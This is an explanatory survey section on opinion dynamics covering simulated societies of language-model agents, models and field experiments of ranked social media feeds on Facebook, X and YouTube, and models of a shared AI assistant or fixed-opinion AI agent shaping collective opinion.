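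### Societies of language models

Some researchers now replace the equations with language models. They give each copy of a model a persona and an opinion, let the copies exchange messages, and score their opinions after each round. These agents can give reasons and respond to them, whereas the equations represent each opinion only as a number between 0 and 1. This doesn't show that the agents change their minds as people do.

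*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people directly. The researchers collected discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four, on 107 topics. Participants privately rated a statement such as "Euthanasia can be justified", discussed it with each of the other three in turn, and rated it again. The researchers then gave each agent one participant's demographic profile, initial opinion, reasons and first post, and had the agents hold the discussions themselves. Groups of agents converged more strongly than the human groups. Training three small models on the human conversations reduced this excess convergence, but the agents still did not update their opinions quite as people did.

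*The Social Laboratory* (2025) found the same tendency, but had no human comparison. Across 362 debates, agents built on a small Llama model moved towards agreement without being told to, and longer debates brought them closer. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a review, describes debates that mixed people with agents based on GPT-4 and Llama 2, models now several generations old. The agents changed their views more often than the people did.

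The agents' final opinions are a bigger problem than how readily they agree. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, ran 764 experiments, mainly with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, in networks of 20 agents. In discussions of bitcoin, the standard deviation of opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. DeGroot's rule predicted quite accurately how fast disagreement would halve in a given network, but not the opinion the agents settled on. When final opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, the rule was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that started against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the agents leaned towards approval.

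Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured this leaning by adding to the classical rules a constant pull towards one opinion, which depends on the model and the topic. This cut the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. Mathematically, the pull works like the pull towards the truth in the Hegselmann–Krause model of truth seekers, except that the opinion need not be true. If the five people in the example give one another equal weight and each puts a tenth of their total weight on a fixed opinion of 0.8, they all agree on 0.476 after one step. Their shared opinion then rises towards 0.8, where it would end up from any starting point.

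An agent that tends to agree with any statement might also seem to have a leaning on the topic. To separate this tendency from an actual leaning, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents debate twelve statements and asked for their opinion on both each statement and its negation, for example that vaccinations are, or are not, necessary for public health. In most of the six models they tested, the model's own leaning on the topic had the largest effect, followed by the partner's opinion. Opinions usually settled after one or two exchanges. The agents' opinions generally converged, but the distance between Grok 4.1 agents hardly shrank. When the researchers trained another model on strongly opinionated Telegram messages about climate change, its leaning shifted to match the messages.

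No classical rule fits all of these results. Probine and colleagues cite studies in which the rules of DeGroot or Friedkin and Johnsen described small groups of agents well, and another in which the Hegselmann–Krause rule described single steps. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), agents converged without following bounded confidence or agreeing with everything. They accepted some opinions more readily than others, and fallacious arguments often swayed them. The choice of language model also matters. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), two language models debated whether a ship whose parts have all been replaced is still the same ship. Contact between agents who disagreed helped them converge, and separating them could preserve the disagreement, but the two models changed their opinions in different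 patterns on comparable networks.

### When agents stand in for people

Consensus in a simulated society is weak evidence that a human society would also reach consensus. The agents agree too easily, and the opinion they agree on may come from the model's training rather than from the discussion. For the same reasons, simulations are unreliable for forecasting which way the public will move on an issue.

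Comparisons between simulations are safer, as long as the model and topic stay the same and only one feature, such as the network, changes. The finding that better-connected agents converge faster comes from this kind of comparison and agrees with the classical theory. But if a model leans so strongly that its agents end up near consensus under every design, researchers cannot learn from them which design would reduce lasting disagreement among people.

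Researchers would expose many of these problems by starting the same simulation from opposite majorities, negating the statement and swapping the model. A result that holds up in all three checks still needs support from human data, because models trained on similar text may share a leaning. But on a social platform whose accounts are run by language models, the agents are the population, and their leanings are part of what researchers want to measure.

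## Feeds that choose what people see

In most of the models so far, chance or a fixed network determines who hears whom. Social media platforms such as Facebook and X instead rank posts, largely by how likely a user is to click, comment or keep watching. People respond more to posts they agree with, so many critics expect feeds to surround people with opinions like their own and push the population's opinions further apart. Modellers have worked out what such a feed might do, and researchers have tested the effects of changing the feeds of tens of thousands of real users.

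### Meeting mostly similar people

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, changed who meets whom in the pairwise Deffuant–Weisbuch model. In the original, all pairs are equally likely to meet. In the new version, person i meets person j with a probability that falls with the distance dᵢⱼ between their opinions:

pᵢ(j) = dᵢⱼ^(−γ) / Σₖ dᵢₖ^(−γ)

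The sum runs over everyone except i, and γ is the strength of the feed's preference for similar people. When γ = 0, this is the original model. The table gives the probability that C, at 0.4 in the running example, meets each of the others when it is C's turn to pick.

| γ | A (0) | B (0.2) | D (0.7) | E (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 19% | 39% | 26% | 16% |
| 2 | 13% | 54% | 24% | 9% |

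With ε = 0.35, C is the only person who can hear both B and D. If B and C meet first and each moves halfway toward the other, both end up at 0.3. They are then too far from D to hear D, so the group stays permanently split. With γ = 0, C is equally likely to pick B or D, but with γ = 2, C picks B more than twice as often as D, which makes this split more likely.

Sîrbu and colleagues simulated 500 people with opinions spread over the whole scale. With ε = 0.35, everyone reached consensus when γ was 0, but extra groups appeared once γ reached 1.3. With ε = 0.32, they appeared before γ reached 1, and at γ = 1.6 the effective number of groups was close to two. With ε = 0.2, where two groups form even when γ is 0, raising γ moved the effective number towards three. They call this polarisation, but in the terms used here it is fragmentation.

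Such a feed also delays agreement even where agreement is possible. With ε = 0.4, the number of meetings needed grows roughly as exp(γ^3.4). Compared with γ = 0, it is nearly three times as high at γ = 1 and about 50 times as high at γ = 1.5. Most meetings are between people who already almost agree, so each meeting changes little. A real population could stay divided for as long as anyone observed it, even if the model predicts eventual consensus. A population that starts with a gap in the middle of the scale needs an even higher ε to reach consensus.

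All this assumes that people move towards the opinions they see. If people with opposing opinions pushed each other further apart, as in Jager and Amblard's model, a feed that separated them would slow their drift to the extremes.

### A feed that learns from clicks

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, left out conversation between users and modelled each user alone with a recommender. They used the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, with a recommended item in place of other people's opinions:

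x(t+1) = s x(0) + β x(t) + (1 − s − β) u(t)

Here s is, as before, stubbornness, β is the weight on the user's current opinion, and u(t) is the position of the recommended item. The recommender registers only a reward, such as clicks, and not the opinion itself. The reward is higher the closer the item is to the user's opinion. The recommender repeats the item that has produced the most reward so far and tries a random new one at regular intervals.

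If the feed never shows a second item, each user's opinion settles at a mixture of their starting opinion and the first item they saw. The starting opinion has a weight of s/(1 − β), which is one third if s is 0.1 and β is 0.7.

Suppose that nobody is stubborn (s = 0), and the recommender happens to show items at 0.7, 0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 to A, B, C, D and E respectively. Each person ends up with the opinion expressed in the item they saw. The group still holds the opinions 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so its average and standard deviation are unchanged, but its members have moved by 0.48 on average. Anonymous polls before and after would show no change. With s = 0.1 and β = 0.7, the same items would reduce the standard deviation from 0.33 to 0.22.

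Lanzetti and colleagues prove a general version for items that follow the same bell curve as the starting opinions. As stubbornness approaches zero, the population's opinions return to their starting distribution, while the average squared change in each person's opinion approaches twice the variance of opinions.

The distribution of opinions does move if the available items differ from what people already think. In a simulation of 5,000 users, Lanzetti and colleagues centred the items at the lower end of the users' range of opinions. The population's opinions shifted down towards the items, although some individuals' opinions did not. A recommender that optimises only for clicks can therefore shift opinion collectively if its content leans one way.

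### A feed that competes with friends

In Candogan, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Social Learning under Platform Influence*, people listen to their friends and to the platform at the same time:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ) + bᵢ (m(xᵢ) − xᵢ)

The left side is how fast person i's opinion changes. On the right, aᵢⱼ is the strength of friend j's influence, bᵢ is the strength of the platform's influence, and m(xᵢ) is the position of the media outlet the platform shows to someone with opinion xᵢ. There are two outlets, one on each side, and the platform shows each person the nearer one. Friends pull opinions together, while the platform pulls them towards the outlets.

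Candogan and colleagues prove that a large, densely connected population made up of two blocs behaves almost like two people. In the two-person case, the outlets are at 0 and 1, each person influences the other with strength a, and the platform influences each of them with strength b. If the two people stay on opposite sides of 0.5, the gap between their opinions settles at b/(2a + b). The gap is about 0.05 if the platform's influence is a tenth as strong as the other person's, 0.33 if the two are equally strong, and 0.83 if the platform's is ten times as strong.

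Such a platform can separate people who nearly agree. If it influences each person as strongly as their friend does, two friends who start at 0.45 and 0.55 end at 0.33 and 0.67. A weak platform can also lead people to agree on an extreme. If the two start at 0.4 and 0.9 and the platform is a tenth as strong as the friend, the friend pulls the first person past 0.5. The platform then switches that person to the outlet at 1, and both people end up at 1. In an extended model with a third, moderate outlet, less disagreement remained when the platform showed that outlet to a wider range of people.

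All three models have a feed that favours similar content, but the possible outcomes across the three are fragmentation, no visible change, lasting disagreement and agreement on an extreme.

### Turning the ranking off

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to run experiments on users who had agreed to take part. Under their agreement, Meta could not block publication of any results.

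In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. But their political knowledge and their polarisation, on issues and in feelings towards the parties, did not differ significantly from those of users with the normal feed.

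In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how much of what all adult US users saw came from like-minded sources. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than 75% from like-minded sources, a smaller share than critics had feared. Political content made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%.

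The researchers then demoted everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the 23,377 participants. The experiment lasted from 24 September to 23 December. Content from like-minded sources fell to 36.2% of what these participants saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group, and content from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning.

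The eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, did not change detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 subgroup comparisons. Participants did, however, respond to the change by engaging with a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw.

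In terms of the Sîrbu model, this was a large intervention. Like-minded views outnumbered opposing ones by 2.6 to 1 in the control group and 1.3 to 1 in the treated group. If like-minded and opposing sources were equally common, this change would be equivalent to cutting γ by almost three quarters. Since most people's friends are like-minded, the equivalent cut is probably larger.

### Emergency measures during the experiment

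Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's normal one, but Meta changed the normal feed during the study. It introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the election, partly to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues object that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024).

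Using a separate set of Meta's data on views of news articles, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that difference. Readers who concluded that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation may have been wrong.

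The two figures are not directly comparable, because the teams defined untrustworthy content differently and studied periods that only partly overlap. The exact effects and timing of most of the 63 measures are also unknown outside Meta. The objection mainly affects the findings about what people saw. The result on opinions still holds for that autumn, but it is harder to extend to the feed that Facebook runs in ordinary times. The objection applies less to the experiment on like-minded sources, because both of its groups stayed on the ranked feed and presumably received the same emergency measures.

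### Choosing among recommended videos

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers to increasingly extreme videos. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface, filled it with real videos and recommendations on gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments.

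In the first three, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. The balanced version recommended two videos that agreed with the one they had just watched, and the slanted version recommended three. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again right after it, and the researchers scored their answers from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

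The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12, but they rarely changed people's opinions. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, they made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The other effects on policy opinions were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

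One reason may be that the treatment was small. With four choices per session, a change of 6 to 12 percentage points is about a quarter to half of one video. The videos themselves had some influence. Among moderates who received slanted recommendations, those who had to start with a conservative video ended slightly more conservative than those who had to start with a liberal one.

The fourth experiment tested the supposed slide into extremism. Participants watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the two versions had the same effect on their opinions. Liu and colleagues also analysed transcripts of videos that YouTube actually recommended and found that the recommendations following extreme videos were, if anything, slightly more moderate.

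The recommendations did not adapt to each viewer's history, and a single session is weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing. Liu and colleagues also accept they could have missed a small group of highly susceptible people. Their results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that recommendations quickly radicalise ordinary viewers.

### Turning the ranking on

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram turned ranking off for people who had used it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also turned it on for people who had been using a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, which includes posts from accounts they don't follow, and a chronological feed of accounts they do. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for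 about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

For these roughly 1,200 people, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Among the other 3,759, switching to the chronological feed changed the overall measure by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation.

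Data from participants' browsers help explain the direction of the shift. The ranked feed contained 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also contained 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. This resembles Lanzetti and colleagues' simulation, in which a supply of content that leans one way moves the whole distribution.

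Switching the ranked feed on probably had a different effect from switching it off because of whom people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. After seven weeks, a return to the chronological feed would have shown them 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched saw. People who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found through it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is also why the chronological feed had no effect on opinions in the Meta experiment.

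The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. The data on followed accounts cover only about half of the participants, and there is no similar evidence for Facebook.

The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats hardly moved, though the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the difference is real, X's ranking moved average opinion to the right and widened the gap between the parties' supporters on these issues, without making them dislike each other more.

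### Demoting hostile posts

Other researchers have rearranged feeds according to what the posts contain. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X without the company's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a study that later appeared in *Science*. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. By this definition, about a tenth of the average feed was hostile.

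The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, who used their feeds normally for three days before seven days of treatment. In one part, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced the number people saw by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised the number by 23%.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did on the 100-degree feeling thermometer, and those who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error for both estimates only just exclude zero. While using the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their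 experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed the answers the researchers hoped for.

Adding about 11 hostile posts a day had roughly as large an effect as demoting 85. Given the uncertainty, this may be a coincidence. But Nyhan and colleagues, who for ethical reasons had only reduced like-minded content, had similarly warned that increasing it might have a larger effect.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The study included 9,386 people, and its treatments ran for up to six months around the 2024 election. Most of the five treatments added or promoted constructive content instead of only removing bad content. Three of them came from a competition among researchers.

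| Change to the feed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Promote posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant fall in affective polarisation |
| Promote these and demote insults and moral outrage | Affective polarisation down 0.042 standard deviations |
| Replace political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the two parties | No significant fall; users reported worse experiences |
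| Replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both sides to value | No significant fall; less time on X |
| Add news on the user's interests from 95 credible outlets | Affective polarisation down 0.044 standard deviations; users reported worse experiences |

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would reverse about two and a half years of growth. But part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side. The 1.5 degrees also isn't directly comparable with the 2.1 degrees reported by Piccardi and colleagues, because they measured only feelings towards the other side.

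Stray and colleagues found no change in empathy with the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, although general trust in other people rose slightly. Average daily use changed little, falling by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit and rising by 0.32 minutes on X. The rise on X suggests that its existing ranking did not maximise time on the site.

Both experiments ran their last survey during the treatment or the day after, so they don't show how long the effect would last once the treatment ended. Stray and colleagues respond that a platform could keep the new ranking in place. One-off interventions against affective polarisation, such as a single exercise or message, have produced an average improvement of 5.4 degrees, but it is less clear that their effects last or that they could reach millions of people.

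### Comparing the models with the experiments

| Experiment | Length of treatment | Change | Opinions on issues | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | Ranking off | No effect | No effect |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | No effect | No effect |
| Liu and colleagues | About 23 minutes | More slanted recommendations | Almost no effect | No consistent effect |
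| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Ranking off | No effect | No effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Ranking on | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Fewer or more hostile posts | – | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | Five new rankings | – | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

(A dash means that the main results do not cover the outcome, and "no effect" means none that the experiment could detect.)

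Changing how much people saw from their own side had little effect, and changing how hostile the posts were had slightly more. The models above include an opinion's position but not its tone. The experiments suggest that tone is an important omission, as does the finding by Keijzer and colleagues that a post's wording seemed to matter more than its distance from the reader's opinion.

The null results on Facebook count strongly against the popular claim that like-minded feeds keep Americans polarised from month to month and that mixing the feeds would soon bring them together. They don't refute the Sîrbu model, because in that model lowering γ can no longer reunite two camps once they are more than ε apart. The model's steps also have no fixed duration, so three months might correspond to many steps or almost none. This makes the model hard to refute and of little use for forecasting.

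None of the three models lets people choose whom to follow, although that choice is the best-supported explanation for the lasting influence of X's ranking. A model with a list of followed accounts would predict that order matters, so a feed could change opinions when people first encounter it and still appear harmless in any later experiment that switches it off. Leaving a platform completely also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that an experiment in which people left Facebook in 2018 did reduce political polarisation.

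Very small effects could also matter if they accumulated. Nyhan and colleagues could detect a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. A change of half that size every three months would escape notice, yet it would add up to 0.4 standard deviations over ten years if it never faded. There is some evidence against such a build-up, since the treatment's effect did not depend on how long people had been on Facebook. The study could also miss a large change in a small group. If 1% of users moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.01 standard deviations.

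Experiments that treat scattered individuals also miss the influence those people would have on each other if everyone were treated. Suppose the five people in the example follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with s = 0.5 and equal weights, and a new feed raises only C's original opinion by 0.1. C's final opinion rises by 0.06 and the others' by 0.01, so comparing C with the rest gives an effect of 0.05. If the feed raised everyone's original opinion by 0.1, everyone's final opinion would rise by 0.1, twice the estimated effect.

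Whether the same reasoning applies to polarisation depends on who talks to whom. If a feed pushes two equally large sides apart and everyone talks to everyone, the two pushes cancel out in conversation, and an experiment on individuals measures the full effect about correctly. If people talk only to their own side, the experiment again finds half of the full effect. Stray and colleagues expect their own results to be underestimates. Their extension did not work on phones, and a new ranking for all users would also give politicians and journalists a reason to write differently. Ranking systems also retrain on what users do, and a trial on a small part of the population cannot reproduce that.

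Conclusions about feeds depend partly on which outcome researchers measure. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's normal ranking changed opinions about Ukraine and the Trump investigations within weeks, but not party identification or feelings towards the parties (affective polarisation). Had they measured only affective polarisation, they would have concluded that the ranking had no political effect. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift. But feelings towards the other party changed within a week when Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to alter the number of hostile posts, so these feelings are not simply slower to respond. X's ranking had instead changed the political balance of the feed.

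## One assistant that everyone consults

Unlike a ranked feed, an assistant could give the same answer to everyone who asks. How closely real assistants match this is an empirical question, but modellers have worked out what would happen if they did.

### An oracle that reports the average

Rodrigo added an assistant of this kind to the Hegselmann–Krause model. It is an oracle, meaning an AI system that only answers questions, and it has no evidence of its own. It reports the average of people's opinions, and each person gives that report a weight w:

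xᵢ(t+1) = w O(t) + (1 − w) [αᵢ τ + (1 − αᵢ) × (average of all opinions within ε)]

O(t) is the oracle's report. The square brackets contain the earlier rule for truth seekers, with αᵢ as the weight on evidence about the true value τ.

Each simulation had 500 people, with starting opinions drawn at random from the whole scale. The true value was 0.8, so the average opinion began about 0.3 too low. Rodrigo varied w from 0.01 to 0.32 and ran every combination of settings five times. In some runs people always took the oracle's report into account, and in others they did so only if it was within ε of their own opinion.

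Rodrigo made four conjectures beforehand. The first was that if nobody had any evidence, a population that always heeded the oracle would reach consensus. This held for every w, and opinions converged at about 0.5. When people heeded the oracle only within ε, they usually stayed in separate clusters. A few of these runs ended in a single cluster, mostly with a low w and a high ε, perhaps because a slow pull gave the groups time to merge.

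The second conjecture was half wrong. Everyone reaches the truth if everyone has some evidence, but Rodrigo had expected the oracle to get them there sooner. People who always heeded it often arrived later, because they first converged around its report and then moved slowly towards the truth together. Part of the delay comes from the rule, which takes some of the weight on the oracle from the weight on evidence. With α = 0.01, a population that has already come together closes 1% of its remaining distance to the truth at each step without an oracle, and at most 0.68% with an oracle at w = 0.32. The delay would be smaller if the weight on the oracle came only from the weight on other people.

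The oracle was most useful when few people had evidence, as the third conjecture predicted. Informed people who rely heavily on evidence otherwise move too fast and leave the others behind, as C left A and B in an earlier example. The oracle lets them pull everyone else along by shifting the average. In one run, only 5% of people had evidence, and the whole population still reached the truth. Rodrigo concludes that this happens only if people put enough weight on the oracle, but under the rule any positive weight is enough if the process runs long enough. The simulations stopped once nobody moved by 0.0001 or more in a step, so they could have ended while people were still approaching the truth very slowly.

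Rodrigo's fourth conjecture, that an oracle averaging only the informed people's opinions would do more good than an ordinary one averaging everyone's, failed. Developers have a similar hope when they train a language model on specialist sources to improve it. The oracle's reports always reached the truth, but people ended up no closer to it than with an ordinary oracle. Those who heeded only reports close to their own opinions often ignored it. People who always heed the oracle should approach the truth faster with this one, but the comparison did not measure speed. If 5% of people already hold the true opinion and w is 0.04, an oracle that averages only their opinions closes 4% of everyone else's distance to the truth in one step, while an oracle that averages all opinions closes 0.2%.

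### Why a shared pull produces agreement

The first result is almost built into the model. If nobody has evidence, each person's new opinion is w times the oracle's report plus 1 − w times the average of the opinions they listen to. The report is the same for everyone, so it cancels out of the difference between any two people:

xᵢ(t+1) − xⱼ(t+1) = (1 − w) × (average that i hears − average that j hears)

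Both averages lie between the lowest and highest opinions in the population, so they differ by at most the range of opinions. The range therefore shrinks at every step to at most 1 − w times its previous size. It halves within 69 steps if w = 0.01 and within two if w = 0.32.

This argument doesn't use ε or depend on what the oracle reports. A constant, or a new random number at each step, would bring people together just as surely as the average does. If people give the oracle different weights, the smallest weight determines how fast they are guaranteed to converge, as long as the report lies within the range of opinions. The simulations therefore show the effect of giving everyone the same input and assuming that nobody finds it too distant to consider. They don't show that averaging opinions is a good way to create consensus.

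### The five people and their assistant

With ε = 0.22, the five people in the running example settled into two camps, with A, B and C at 0.2 and D and E at 0.8. We now add an oracle that reports their current average, 0.44, and set w to 0.1.

If all five take the oracle into account, the gap between the camps shrinks by a tenth at each step, from 0.6 to 0.21 after ten steps. That is less than ε, so in the eleventh step everyone hears everyone else and all five reach 0.44. If they take the oracle into account only when it is within ε of their own opinion, nothing changes, because 0.44 is 0.24 away from one camp and 0.36 away from the other.

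With ε = 0.25 the same two camps form, but the report is now close enough for A, B and C to respond to it. They move towards it while D and E stay where they are, which raises the average. D and E start to respond only when the oracle reports 0.55, and all five end up there. The larger camp moves further than it would have if everyone had responded from the start, because it was nearer to the average.

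Rodrigo left rival oracles for future work, but the example shows how they could keep two camps apart. Suppose that A, B and C consult one assistant, D and E consult another, and each assistant reports the average opinion of its own users. The reports are 0.2 and 0.8, so each camp gets its own opinion back. The gap remains whatever the value of w, even though everyone fully heeds their assistant.

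However, this separation is fragile. If C switches to the other assistant and is influenced by it no matter how far apart their opinions are, C's opinion rises and pulls A's and B's up with it, while also lowering the average that D and E receive. After 19 steps, all five people's opinions are close enough to influence one another, and they end at 0.43.

### Stubborn users

Consensus also fails if people hold on to their original opinions. Adding the stubbornness s from the Friedkin–Johnsen model gives:

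xᵢ(t+1) = s xᵢ(0) + (1 − s) [w O(t) + (1 − w) × (average of all opinions within ε)]

The shared report still cancels when one person's opinion is subtracted from another's, but their original opinions do not. As long as the camps cannot hear each other, the gap between them settles at s/(s + w − sw) times its original size. The table shows the result when all five people listen to the oracle with w = 0.1 and are attached to their camps' opinions, 0.2 and 0.8.

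| Stubbornness (s) | A, B and C end at | D and E end at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

The outcome changes abruptly between 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05, the oracle brings the camps within ε of each other, and conversation then removes most of the remaining disagreement. At 0.1, the oracle leaves them 0.32 apart, which is too far for conversation to begin.

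The same holds for a leader whom everyone follows. *Consensus as a Nash Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game* (2017) gives the example of a political analyst who reaches people through electronic media, and proves that followers adopt the leader's opinion in the long run only if they are not stubborn at all. Stubborn followers end up between the leader's opinion and their own original one. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, assume that everyone is somewhat stubborn. The AI system in their model acts as an "invisible neighbor" that pulls the whole population in one direction without making everyone agree.

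### An inaccurate average

Any common report can produce consensus, so its content mainly affects which view people converge on. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in DeGroot's model. Each person starts with one unbiased but imprecise piece of information, so the plain average of these is the best estimate available. An AI system reports a weighted average in which some people count for more, for instance because they write more online. Beliefs still converge, but possibly on a worse estimate than people would have reached without the AI.

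In a version with a majority and a minority who talk mainly among themselves, conversation alone gives the majority too much influence. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, an AI system that gives the majority more than 80% of the weight always makes the estimate worse. Giving the minority extra weight can help, but only when the two groups are moderately separated. Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one general system with several specialised ones, each trained on the people who know its topic. Replacing the specialised systems with the general one worsens beliefs on at least one topic, because no single set of weights can favour the right experts on every topic.

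The opposite error is to present a minority as equal to the majority. If the oracle in the example reports the midpoint between the two camps instead of the true average, the five people agree on 0.48 instead of 0.44. Araújo (2026), in *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics*, derives a general formula for this drift. While both camps find the summary close enough to follow, the average opinion moves at a rate of

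λ × (reported share − true share) × gap

where λ is the proportion of people's exposure that comes from the summary, and the shares are those of the camp with the higher opinion. An audit that looked only at the distance between the camps would miss this movement, because the error has no effect on that distance.

Araújo's model also includes repulsion, so direct contact drives distant camps further apart. A summary that presents only a central position hides the distance that would have repelled them, and attracts both. If repulsion is η times as strong as attraction, the camps move together instead of apart once the summary's share of exposure, λ, exceeds η/(1 + η), which is about 29% for η = 0.4. As in the other models, this happens only if the summary is close enough to both camps to attract them.

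Random errors in an assistant's summaries shift average opinion more when everyone reads the same summary. A shared error moves everyone in the same direction, however large the population is. If each person instead gets a separately generated summary with its own error, opinions spread out a little, but the errors largely cancel in the average. Among a million people, the average typically shifts only a thousandth as far as it would with a shared summary. This holds only if the errors are independent, because a bias common to all the summaries would not cancel.

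### AI participants with fixed opinions

An oracle that reports the average opinion changes its answer as people change their minds. Other models treat the AI system as a participant whose opinion never changes. If that opinion influences everyone, however far it is from their own, and nobody is stubborn, they all end up agreeing with it whether it is right or wrong, just as truth seekers end up at the truth.

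*Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) divides people into three types. Non-users listen only to other people, full users copy the AI system's opinion, and partial users listen to both, but only to opinions within ε of their own. The researchers simulated 7,986 combinations of settings 100 times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of final opinions averaged 0.13 when nobody used the AI system, 0.19 when everyone was a partial user, and 0 when everyone was a full user.

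Li and colleagues describe the difference between the first two figures as 38.6% more diversity and present it as a benefit of partial use. But a larger standard deviation can also mean polarisation. With ε = 0.35, the five people in the example reached consensus at 0.433. Suppose they start again from the same opinions, but are joined by an AI system whose opinion is fixed at 1 and which has the same weight as a person. D and E are close enough to be influenced by it, so their opinions move upwards. After two steps, D and C are too far apart to influence each other. A, B and C end at 0.29, while D and E approach 1. The standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.35 only because the AI system has divided people who would otherwise have agreed.

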